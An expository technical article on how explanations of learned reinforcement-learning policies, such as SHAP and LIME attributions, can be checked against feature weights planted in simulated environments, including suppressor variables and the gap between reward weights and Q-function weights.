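# Testing explanations of learned policies against known feature weights in simulated environments

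## Learned policies, feature weights and the reason for testing in simulation

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A video platform uses one to choose the next clip for a viewer, and a clinic might use one to decide whether a patient should start a treatment now or wait. Engineers often train policies on data instead of writing the rules by hand, and a learned policy doesn't include an explanation of its choices. A common way to explain them is to report feature weights. A feature is a measurable property of the situation, such as the length of a clip or how active the viewer has been, and its weight is how strongly the policy's scores change when the feature changes.

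Suppose a platform's analysts run two explanation methods on the same recommendation policy, for the same viewer and clip. One method ranks the viewer's recent activity first, and the other ranks the match between the clip's topic and the viewer's tastes first. The analysts have a log of what the policy showed and what viewers did next, but it does not record the correct feature weights, so they cannot use it to check which ranking is right.

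Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often seen such disagreement. The same study compared six methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants using only seven features. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings, so the features that one method ranked high, the other tended to rank low. The researchers also showed practitioners such conflicts and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

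Those models classify or predict, but researchers apply the same methods to policies. Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust. In response, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets engineers control, during training, how much explanations disagree. That may well be useful, but it doesn't settle which method is right, since two methods can agree on the wrong weights.

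### States, actions and the Q-function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy from rewards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary, which fits the video platform. The state is a list of features describing the situation, here the viewer and the clip on screen. The action is the clip to show next. The reward is a number received after each action, such as 1 if the viewer finishes the clip and 0 otherwise. The new clip becomes part of the next state, and the policy chooses again.

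The goal is to maximize total reward over the session, so the best next clip may not be the one the viewer is most likely to finish. A sensational clip might keep the viewer watching for two minutes and then make them leave the platform. The Q-function accounts for these later effects. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes it as the expected total reward for choosing a given action in a given state. That total depends on what happens afterwards, and the version used here assumes good decisions from then on. The policy computes Q for every available clip and shows the one with the highest value.

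The most readable form of a Q-function is a linear one, a sum of weight times feature:

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

This example uses three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how active the viewer has been today, how well the clip's topic matches the viewer's history, and how new the clip is. Two clips are available.

| Feature | Weight | Clip A: value | Clip A: weight × value | Clip B: value | Clip B: weight × value |
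|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer activity | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Topic match | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Newness | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Q | | | 3.15 | | 3.10 |

The policy shows clip A because doing so gives an expected 3.15 finished clips over the rest of the session, compared with 3.10 for clip B. An error of 0.1 in the weight on newness is enough to change this decision. If the weight were 1.1 instead of 1.0, clip A would score 3.17 and clip B 3.19, so the policy would show clip B.

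Viewer activity has the largest weight and supplies about half of clip A's score, but it doesn't influence the choice because it adds 1.60 to both clips. An explanation of why the score is 3.15 should therefore put activity first, while an explanation of why the policy chose clip A should leave activity out and point to topic match. Both of the conflicting lists from the start of the section could be correct. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) draws this distinction in general terms, separating explanations of an agent's behaviour from explanations of its outcomes and of its predictions. Some disagreements between methods are therefore not errors, and in a fair test every method must be used to answer the same question before any is judged wrong.

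### Learning from a fixed log

A platform often can't or won't learn its Q-function by experimenting on viewers. It can instead use batch learning, often called offline learning, which works only from a fixed log of past decisions and their results. Cheng and colleagues recommend it where experiments are expensive or risky. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, add that in medicine and marketing a new policy may need formal approval before anyone can try it.

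With a log of sessions that all have the same number of steps, the usual procedure is a chain of regressions that runs backwards. It starts at the last step because nothing follows it: the value of an action there is just the reward it brings, and an ordinary least-squares regression of that reward on the features gives the last step's weights. One step earlier, the value of an action also includes whatever the session can still earn. So the analyst builds a target for each logged session:

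target at step t = reward at step t + highest Q available at step t + 1

and regresses this target on the features at step t. Then the analyst moves back another step, and so on to the first. Least squares fits here because the Q-function is the average of this target given the features, and averages of that kind are what least squares estimates. As Yi and colleagues put it, a problem with T steps becomes T least-squares problems.

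The target uses the highest value predicted for the next step, whichever clip the platform actually showed. Suppose a viewer finished the clip at step 5, for a reward of 1. The model for step 6 gives 0.6 to the clip the platform showed next and 0.9 to the best clip it could have shown. The target for step 5 is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, not 1.6. The procedure values an early decision as if good decisions followed it, so the old policy's later mistakes don't lower that value.

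Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, work through a medical case with 500 simulated patients. Each patient has two yes-or-no treatment decisions, a measurement before each decision, and one outcome at the end. The second-stage regression gives a rule to treat if the second measurement is below 312. Wang and Tom then replace each patient's recorded outcome with the model's estimate of the outcome under that rule. They run the first-stage regression on those estimates and get a second rule, to treat if the first measurement is below 204. One patient had treatment both times and an outcome of 898. Her second measurement was 331, so the rule advises against the second treatment, and her outcome is replaced with 725. Although the rule is meant to improve outcomes, this estimate is lower than her recorded outcome. Wang and Tom attribute such cases to random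 variation in the outcomes and to a second-stage model of the wrong form.

That oddity points to two weaknesses of the chain. First, the targets at every step but the last contain estimates, so an error in a late weight carries over into the earlier ones. Second, taking a maximum can make a linear function nonlinear. According to *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012), the last stage is a standard regression on observed data, whereas a linear model of an earlier stage only approximates a more complex relationship. Wang and Tom show that even when the last Q-function is exactly linear, the one before it averages over a quantity that switches between treating and not treating, so it can be far from linear. An early step may therefore have no exactly correct set of weights to compare an explanation with.

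### Reading the weights or computing them afterwards

An analyst can explain a linear Q-function by reading its coefficients, as in the table above. This explanation is intrinsic, meaning that it comes directly from a model whose form people can follow. Saulières contrasts it with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, whether or not anyone can read the policy itself.

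Neural networks are used for their performance. They can capture relationships that a weighted sum misses, such as newness mattering only to very active viewers, but they have thousands of internal parameters, and none of them is "the weight on newness". Yi and colleagues, among others, regard post-hoc explanations as often unreliable, and this claim can be tested. Two post-hoc methods are especially common.

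*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and measures how much each one shifts the expected prediction. It then averages each feature's shifts over every possible order of the features. The resulting SHAP values add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

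LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), instead approximates the opaque model near one input. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They hold only near that input, so a feature that matters there may not matter overall.

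The two methods produce different kinds of numbers, so any comparison with the weights needs a conversion first. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. If the average clip has a newness of 0.5, then newness, with its weight of 1.0, gets a SHAP value of −0.3 for clip A and +0.4 for clip B, so even the sign can differ when the weight is the same. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable.

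### Setting the weights in advance

A model can predict accurately without having found the right weights. Suppose new clips on the platform are always the popular ones, so newness and popularity have the same value in every logged session. A model with a weight of 1.0 on newness and none on popularity then makes exactly the same predictions as a model with those weights reversed. No amount of such data can distinguish the two models, and an accurate explanation of either could still mislead the people who make the clips.

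Cheng and colleagues describe the usual way to check an explanation on real data, which is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the agent's performance drops. This tests whether the explanation matches the model, but not whether the model has learned what viewers care about. Testing that requires knowing the correct answer beforehand, and Krishna and colleagues note that in most real applications no one knows it.

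Simulation avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the weights first. The researcher then writes a program that calculates rewards from the features using those weights, plus some random noise. The program generates a log of decisions and rewards, which a learning algorithm processes like any other log. The researcher trains a policy on the log without giving the algorithm the weights, obtains an explanation of the trained policy, and compares the weights in the explanation with those in the program. Yi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simulated video platform where every feature had the same weight. The researcher can also rerun the program with newness and popularity varying separately, which may never happen on a real platform.

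Such a test involves three weights for each feature, which are easy to confuse. The true weight is the one the researcher set in the simulator. The model weight is the one the trained model actually uses, which may differ from the true weight. The estimated weight is the one given in the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts it had not seen in training. According to LIME, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. If LIME was accurate, its explanation described the model well even though the model had learned little about how the two subjects differ, and it would be a mistake to read the listed words as facts about atheism.

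With a linear model, the estimated weight is the model weight because the explanation consists of the model's own coefficients, so any difference from the true weight must come from training. A neural network has no such coefficient, and the effect of newness may differ between viewers, so the researcher has to measure the model weight, for instance by changing newness slightly and recording how the output changes. A post-hoc method can then add its own error to any error from training.

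The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the true weight on newness is 1.0 and the network has learned 0.7. An explanation that reports 0.7 describes the network correctly, even though it misses the true weight by 0.3. If it reports 1.0 instead, it matches the simulator but is wrong about the policy that will choose the clips.

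## Choosing what counts as the true weight

Suppose the simulator's weight on newness is 1.0 and the network has learned 0.7. Before scoring any method, the researcher has to decide which of the two numbers an explanation should match. Published tests differ in which one they use.

Yi and colleagues score explanations against the weights in the data-generating process, the rule their simulator uses to turn features into rewards. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) applied the same principle to biological data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Using gene measurements from patients with leukaemia, they picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then counted how many of the 40 genes each explanation ranked near the top.

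Other researchers score explanations against each feature's influence on the trained model's output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, remove one part of an input, record how much the prediction changes, and treat that change as the part's correct importance. By this standard, an explanation that gives 0.7 for newness is correct even though the simulator uses 1.0.

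A third standard is statistical association between the feature and the target, which is what the model has to predict. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) argues that a feature can be important only if its value and the target are statistically dependent. This necessary condition rules features out, but it doesn't determine how much weight the remaining ones deserve.

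In a linear simulator with independent features, all three standards pick out the same features if the model has learned the weights well. They differ when the features are correlated.

### When the model learns a different rule

In *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for testing explanation methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) give the standard argument against using the data-generating weights as the true weights. Suppose a researcher builds a dataset with four features, A, B, C and D, whose labels depend only on A and B. C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model trained on this dataset may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation method that ranks C and D highest would then describe the model correctly, but a comparison with the researcher's labelling rule would mark it wrong on every feature. They credit the underlying point to Faber and colleagues, and add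 that the problem grows as the labelling rule becomes more complex.

How likely this is depends on the training method. With a linear rule and a large enough log, ordinary least squares would give C a weight near zero, because C adds nothing once A is in the regression. It is more likely when two features nearly duplicate each other, or when the training method penalizes using many features. The lasso, a form of least squares that pushes many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep only some features from a correlated group, and may keep the wrong ones.

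Chen and colleagues trained a lasso on their gene data and explained it with two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in features whose values have not yet been revealed. Interventional SHAP fills in those values without regard to the known ones, and in a linear model it gives credit only to features with a nonzero weight. Observational SHAP, also called conditional SHAP, fills in values that fit the known ones, so a gene with a weight of zero can still receive credit through a correlated gene that the model uses. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes, even though it followed the lasso's own weights less closely, because it partly made up for the lasso's arbitrary choices among correlated genes. When the researchers instead trained an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, the model itself spread the credit. The score therefore depended on the training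 method as well as the explanation method.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this ambiguity the blame problem. It arises when an explanation scores badly and nobody can tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. He argues that tests against synthetic data always have this problem, since it is hard to prove that a model has learned the rule its makers intended.

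Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by generating data with independent features, so that C could no longer stand in for A. Their generator groups the data into well-separated clusters and randomly chooses which features determine the labels within each cluster. They offer a proof that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the intended rule. Akhavan Rahnama disputes this with a plot of a neural network trained on data of this kind. The official answer gives the horizontal feature no importance in one cluster, yet the nearest boundary between the network's two predicted classes separates points by that feature. The network needs the feature to tell the clusters apart, even if it doesn't affect the labels inside that cluster.

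Tests that use no synthetic answer can have the same problem. In one of Akhavan Rahnama's examples, LIME highlights the body of a bird in a photograph. A tester removes those pixels, and the model still predicts a bird. The model may be making a confident but unfounded prediction about a picture unlike anything in its training data, so the test does not establish the usual conclusion that LIME was wrong about the body.

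He prefers instead to explain a model that people can already read, such as a logistic regression, and compare the explanation with the model's own terms. Any mismatch is then an error in the explanation. But researchers developed these methods for opaque models, and a method that explains a logistic regression accurately may still fail on a neural network.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the same position. They separate the features responsible for the target from the features that influence the model, and use the latter as their ground truth even where the model relies on spurious correlations. On this view, an explanation that reveals such reliance is correct.

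The argument convincingly shows that a low score against the simulator's weights does not prove that SHAP or LIME misread the network. The score is still useful, but it is best read as a measure of the whole pipeline, the model and the explanation together. Someone who wants to learn what viewers respond to will use both, and if the result is C and D, they have learned something false, whichever part caused the error.

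### A feature that carries no information and still gets a weight

Statistical association became part of the debate because of suppressor variables. These features have no statistical association with the target, but a good model uses them to cancel noise in other features.

The simplest example has two features. The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and n is random noise independent of z.

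x₁ = z + n

x₂ = n

If z is −1 and n is 1.3, then x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is 1.3. A model that uses only the sign of x₁ wrongly predicts that z is 1. A model with the weights (1, −1) computes 0.3 − 1.3 = −1, which is exactly right. It is exact in every case, because x₁ − x₂ = (z + n) − n = z.

Now suppose the model's only input is x₂. If x₂ is 1.3, the noise was 1.3, and z is still equally likely to be −1 or 1. No model can predict z better than chance from x₂ alone, yet the perfect model gives x₂ as large a weight as it gives x₁.

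x₂ scores −1 by the standard of influence on the model, the same magnitude as x₁. It is unimportant by the standard of association, because it is independent of z. The data-generating standard is harder to apply, because the answer depends on how the researcher wrote the program. If the program draws z first and then builds the features from it, as above, x₂ contains none of the signal and scores 0. Neither feature then affects the target, since changing x₁ or x₂ afterwards would not change z, but x₁ does have a coefficient of 1 on the signal.

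But the researcher could also write a program that draws the two features first, with x₁ always 1 above or 1 below x₂, and then computes the reward as x₁ − x₂. The log would contain the same values in the same proportions. In that program the weight on x₂ really is −1, so raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the reward by 1.

| Standard | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Data-generating process, target drawn first | 1 (coefficient of the signal) | 0 |
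| Data-generating process, reward computed from features | 1 | −1 |
| Influence on the trained model | 1 | −1 |
| Association with the target | important | unimportant |

Simulators for learned policies usually compute the reward from the features. In such a simulator, a feature can have a true weight of −1 and no association with the reward, so a researcher who knows the weights can't assume that the other standards will match them. Researchers also can't identify the right row of the table from the log alone.

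Suppressors occur in ordinary data too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model adjusts for age. A doctor who sees a large weight on age may wrongly conclude that older people get the disease more often.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work through a case with numbers. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified model, the reading is

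glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. An extra 100 units of carbohydrate therefore raise the reading exactly as much as diabetes does. A high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading after a small one, and the Shapley values for carbohydrates come out negative. Read naively, they say that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

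### From a 64-pixel benchmark to a proposed remedy

Wilming and colleagues turned the two-feature example into a benchmark several years ago, and it shaped the later debate. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The signal that distinguishes the classes appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varies from image to image regardless of class, appears in the upper left and upper right. The upper right pixels are therefore suppressors. They carry no information about the class by themselves, but a model can use them to remove the distractor from the upper left corner, where it overlaps with the signal.

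Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. On new images, the classifiers performed at chance with no signal and almost perfectly with the strongest. The researchers scored each explanation method by how well it separated signal pixels from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle one feature's values and measure the loss in accuracy. SHAP did moderately well. The best methods approached 1, among them the linear activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. The classifier's own weights also marked the upper right corner as important, so the failure was not limited to post-hoc explanations.

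The pattern method was almost guaranteed a high score, because it computes something very close to the association that the benchmark uses as its answer key. In the two-feature example, its score for x₂ is the covariance of x₂ with x₁ − x₂, which is v − v = 0 if the noise has variance v. The poor results for LIME and SHAP are more informative, since people do read their output as a list of features connected to the target.

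Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulations with algebra. In their version each feature has its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c between the two noises, and only x₁ contains the signal. The ratio of the best linear model's weights is

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With no correlation, the suppressor gets no weight. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise three times as large in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is −2.4 times that of the informative feature. Selecting features by absolute weight would then pick the uninformative one first.

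The same paper derives the score each explanation method gives x₂. LIME, both versions of SHAP, and integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input, all give it a nonzero score whenever the noises are correlated. The observational version of SHAP therefore doesn't get rid of suppressors even though it accounts for the correlations, and it makes the score for x₂ depend partly on the value of x₁. The pattern method gives x₂ a score of exactly zero, as do a few other methods that use the covariances in the training data.

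Tests that remove a feature and measure the change in the model's accuracy also assign importance to the suppressor. In the two-feature example, deleting x₂ leaves the model with z + n, and its mean squared error rises from 0 to v. The test correctly shows that the model relies on x₂, but it wrongly suggests that x₂ is related to the target. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their algebra covers only linear data and that real suppressors are rarely perfectly unrelated to the target. They don't know what the correct importance should be for a suppressor that is slightly related to the target.

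*Explainable AI needs formalization* turns these results into a general requirement for explanation methods. Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the statistical association property if every feature it marks as important is associated with the target. They list eleven methods or variants without this property, and argue that such methods can't reliably serve their intended purposes, including scientific discovery and checking models against expert knowledge. They extend the criticism to supposedly interpretable models, such as linear ones, whose weights can't be understood without knowing how the features are related.

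They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, with an example that carries over to x₁ and x₂. If the noise rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the model's output doesn't change. If someone raises only the x₂ input by 1, the output falls by 1. The output therefore depends on x₂ in the model's formula but is statistically independent of x₂ across the data.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal, a remedy for opaque models. It starts with the simple linear model that LIME or a similar method fits near one input. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across nearby training examples, and reports this instead of the linear model's weights. A feature that only cancels noise should then score close to zero. PatternLocal uses the linear model's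 output rather than the true labels because using the labels would explain the task and ignore the model.

They test the idea on a target that depends on the product of two hidden signals, with a third feature as the suppressor. Gradients, LIME and a SHAP variant all give the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal reduces it almost to zero. However, the derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset. The features covary differently in a very narrow neighbourhood, so the suppressor's importance may not cancel exactly there.

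On a benchmark of 64 × 64 images containing simple block shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the nonlinear tasks, except in the hardest setting, where the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise. There it scored no better than two standard edge-detection filters, and sometimes worse. An edge filter doesn't use the model, so its good score shows that a test based purely on the data can reward a method that explains nothing about the model. The filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known correct pixels. This kept the comparison fair, but nobody can do it on real data, where the correct answer is unknown. PatternLocal also needs enough representative training data near each input.

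### Why an auditor may still want to know about x₂

A good reply to these arguments is that the model really does depend on x₂. Suppose the system that records x₂ breaks and sends zeros. In the earlier case, where z is −1 and the noise is 1.3, the model now outputs 0.3 and gets the sign wrong. An auditor who had read an explanation that gave x₂ zero importance would have had no reason to monitor that input. Haufe and colleagues accept part of this point, agreeing that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs the full list of features the model uses, including suppressors.

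Chen and colleagues compared the two versions of SHAP in practice, using a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features with each version, then set up to ten of them to the average value, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk. Rankings from interventional SHAP lowered the predicted risk far more, because observational SHAP assigns some credit to features that the model hardly uses. An applicant who wants a different decision from this particular bank needs an explanation of the model, though changing these features may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

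Even auditors sometimes want to know about more than the model's direct inputs. In another of their experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave that feature no credit, but observational SHAP gave it some because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. That credit would be an error in a list of the features the model uses, but it could be a useful warning if the missing feature were race and the model were using a substitute for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate, in which some researchers see such credit as a benefit and others see it as a paradox.

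An auditor can't tell from a model's weight on a feature why the model uses it. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight on sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and past performance ratings. As Haufe and colleagues point out, it may instead be subtracting an irrelevant difference between the sexes from some other measurement, which makes its output less dependent on sex. Similarly, a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of one class is a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a watermark that merely overlaps the object, which an ideal model would use only to subtract it from the picture. The watermark influences the output in both cases, so the auditor should first learn of the influence and then examine the data to find out the watermark's role.

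The association standard can also fail, because it misses features that predict the reward only in combination. Suppose newness and viewer activity are each either −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and the reward is their product. A new clip then earns 1 with an active viewer and −1 with an inactive one. Neither feature alone predicts the reward, so both fail the association standard, although together they determine the reward completely. Martin and Haufe use an example of this kind to argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

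Their proposal changes the Shapley calculation. To measure one feature's importance, it treats the others as if someone had set their values by hand, which breaks the misleading link between breakfast and diabetes. Carbohydrates then get no importance, while newness and activity in the product example would both keep theirs. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which someone who wrote a simulator has but a platform with only a log usually doesn't.

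### Matching the standard to the question

Since each standard answers a different question, the choice should follow from what the reader of the explanation wants to know.

If the question is about the world, such as what makes viewers finish clips, the explanation should be compared with the weights in the data-generating process. This suits a simulator like that of Yi and colleagues, where the researcher wrote the reward rule. The score then measures the model and the explanation together, so a bad result for a neural network explained with SHAP does not by itself show that SHAP is at fault.

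If the question is about the model, such as which inputs could change its recommendations, the reference is each feature's influence on the model's output. Suppressors, shortcuts and mistakes all count in full. An explanation should not lose marks for reporting that a model relies on C and D when it does.

If the researcher wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome, for example to decide which to investigate further, the reference is association with the outcome. A suppressor should then score zero, even if a perfect model needs it. The researcher should also test combinations of features before discarding any, because in the product example neither newness nor activity is associated with the outcome on its own.

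## Building a simulated environment with known weights

How much a check against known weights can establish depends on where the program uses the weights and which situations the log records. Yi and colleagues' simulator has two versions, a larger one that tests how well each learning method performs and a smaller one that tests the explanations.

### Two versions of a video platform

The performance test has 10 users and 30 videos. Each user has a fixed list of 20 features, which the program draws from a standard normal distribution. Each video has two lists, 28 features that describe it as the clip on screen and 24 that describe it as a candidate for the next clip. A session runs like this:

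1. The program puts a random video on screen.
2. It joins the user's 20 features to the 28 features of the clip on screen. These 48 numbers are the state.
3. A policy picks one of the 30 videos, and the program appends that video's 24 action features, which makes 72 in all.
4. The program rescales the 72 numbers so that their squares add up to 1.
5. It computes an outcome from them.
6. The chosen video becomes the clip on screen, and the session continues from step 2 until it has run for 20 time steps.

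Yi and colleagues generated 1,000 sessions and used half for training and half for testing. The outcome at time step t is

y_t = r_t + x_t · θ_{t+1} + ε_t

where x_t is the rescaled list of features, θ_{t+1} is a list of true weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The term r_t is a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, and ε_t is normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

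The program draws 72 new weights for every time step. The first 36 come from a normal distribution around 1 and the other 36 from one around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. It then scales the weight vector to unit length, which leaves each weight near 0.12 or −0.12. The 24 action features come last in the vector, so all of their weights are negative.

The interpretability test uses the same formula and the same number of sessions (1,000), but it has only 5 video features, 5 user features and 5 action features, and each session has 6 steps. All 15 features have the same true weight, which stays constant across steps. If the weight vector has length 1, as in the larger test, each weight is 1/√15, or about 0.26.

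Rescaling the features makes each one depend on the others. Raw features of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. If the first rises to 4, both become 0.71, so the second falls even though its raw value is unchanged. With a weight of 1 on each, the total only rises from 1.40 to 1.41. The true weights therefore apply to the rescaled features, and an explanation computed on the raw features would need to be checked against different values.

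### Reward weights and Q-function weights

A researcher who writes a reward rule knows the weights in the reward, but a policy that plans ahead uses the weights in the Q-function. Over several steps, the two sets of weights can differ, even in sign.

One example is a session of two steps. The state s is a single number that represents the viewer's engagement, and the action a is 1 for a sensational clip and 0 for an ordinary one.

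reward = s + 0.2a

next state = 0.5s − 0.4a

At the second step nothing follows, so Q equals the reward and the weights are 1 on s and 0.2 on a. The best action there is a = 1, which makes the second step worth its state plus 0.2. Putting in the formula for the next state gives the first step:

Q = s + 0.2a + (0.5s − 0.4a) + 0.2 = 1.5s − 0.2a + 0.2

The weight on a changes from 0.2 in the reward to −0.2 in the Q-function. If engagement starts at 1, an ordinary clip earns 1 now and 0.7 at the second step, for a total of 1.7. A sensational clip earns 1.2 now but lowers engagement to 0.1, so the second step earns only 0.3 and the total is 1.5. An explanation that gives a weight of −0.2 is correct for the Q-function, but a researcher who compared it with the reward weight would record an error of 0.4 and a wrong sign.

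For longer sessions the same calculation runs backwards one step at a time. Call the Q weight on the state p and the Q weight on the action q. At the last step they are 1 and 0.2. At any earlier step,

p now = 1 + 0.5 × (p at the next step)

q now = 0.2 − 0.4 × (p at the next step)

In a three-step session, the first-step weights are therefore 1.75 and −0.4. With several state features, each product becomes a sum over the next state's features.

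This works because choosing the best next action only adds a constant, provided that the same actions are available in every state and their effects don't depend on the state. If the last reward were instead s × a, with a either −1 or 1, the best action would earn the absolute value of s, which no single weight on s can describe. The researcher could still compute the correct Q-values, but not a correct list of weights.

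### Whether the planted weights are Q weights

Yi and colleagues compare the estimated weights with θ, and in their theory θ stands for the weights of the optimal Q-function. Whether the weights in the simulator are optimal Q weights is less clear. In the same notation, the target that the backward chain of regressions uses at step t is

r_t + the highest value of x_{t+1} · θ_{t+1} over all possible next actions

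The simulator's formula has a similar layout to the theory's, but it uses the current features x_t instead of the next ones and contains no search for the highest value. Yi and colleagues also use "reward" for both r_t, when describing their data from Kuaishou, a real video platform, and y_t, when describing the interpretability test.

If r_t is the reward, the optimal Q weights are all zero, so the planted weights can't be optimal. No feature influences r_t, and r_t averages zero, so every choice of videos has an average reward of zero.

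If y_t is the reward, θ contains reward weights, which equal the Q weights only at the last step. In the interpretability test, the user stays the same for all six steps, so the user's features also count towards every later reward. If w is the common true weight and we ignore the rescaling, the correct Q weight on a user feature is w at the last step, 2w at the step before, and 6w at the first. The features of the clip on screen keep a weight of w throughout, because the next choice replaces that clip. The action features may have no exact Q weights, because the chosen video's five on-screen features also affect the next reward, and a weighted sum of its action features can't generally reproduce that effect.

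y_t may also have been meant as a ready-made regression target. Then θ_{t+1} does contain the coefficients that a regression of y_t on x_t should recover, but the simulation becomes a series of separate regressions, with no planning and no errors passed back from later steps. The numbering would also be off by one, because the paper compares the estimate for step t with θ_t. This matters in the performance test, which has new weights at every step, but not in the interpretability test.

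Yi and colleagues don't say which of these they intended. If each step was a separate regression, a flat line is the right reference for every feature. But if they ran their full backward procedure with y_t as the reward, a perfect estimate of a user weight at the first step would be about six times as high as that line.

A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by planting the Q weights directly. The method is to choose θ for every step and then compute each reward as

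reward at step t = x_t · θ_t − (highest value of x_{t+1} · θ_{t+1} over the next actions) + noise

with nothing subtracted at the last step. When the learning procedure adds the highest next value back in, the two terms cancel and x_t · θ_t is left, so the optimal Q-function is exactly linear with the chosen weights. The price is a reward that is hard to interpret, as it falls whenever the next state is a good one.

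### Synthetic data without sequences

This difficulty doesn't arise in most earlier tests with known weights, because they have no sessions. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic datasets. Each dataset combines a known distribution of features with a rule that turns the features into a label. The rule can be a linear function, a step function, a sum of curves, or a linear function whose weights differ between regions.

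The known distribution is the main advantage. Exact Shapley values require the model's average output when only some features are known, and real data may contain hardly any examples of a given combination of feature values. A researcher who knows the distribution can calculate that average. For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.5 and one equals 2, the other averages 1. Liu and colleagues use such calculations to compare explanations with the trained model's behaviour, and they don't score explanations against the planted weights. In the terms of the previous section, XAI-Bench mostly tests influence on the model.

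The other common source is older. In 2013, Cortez and Embrechts, in *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques*, proposed ways to measure how much each input matters to an opaque model, and their synthetic functions are still in use. The R package rminer includes them as ready-made data, and rminer's *Synthetic regression and classification datasets for measuring input importance* lists five regression and four classification sets of 1,000 rows each. A simpler set with two inputs, described in rminer's *sin1 regression dataset*, has the formula

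y = 0.7 sin(πx₁/2000) + 0.3 sin(πx₂/2000)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use one of the functions with three inputs between 0 and 1. The label is positive when

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

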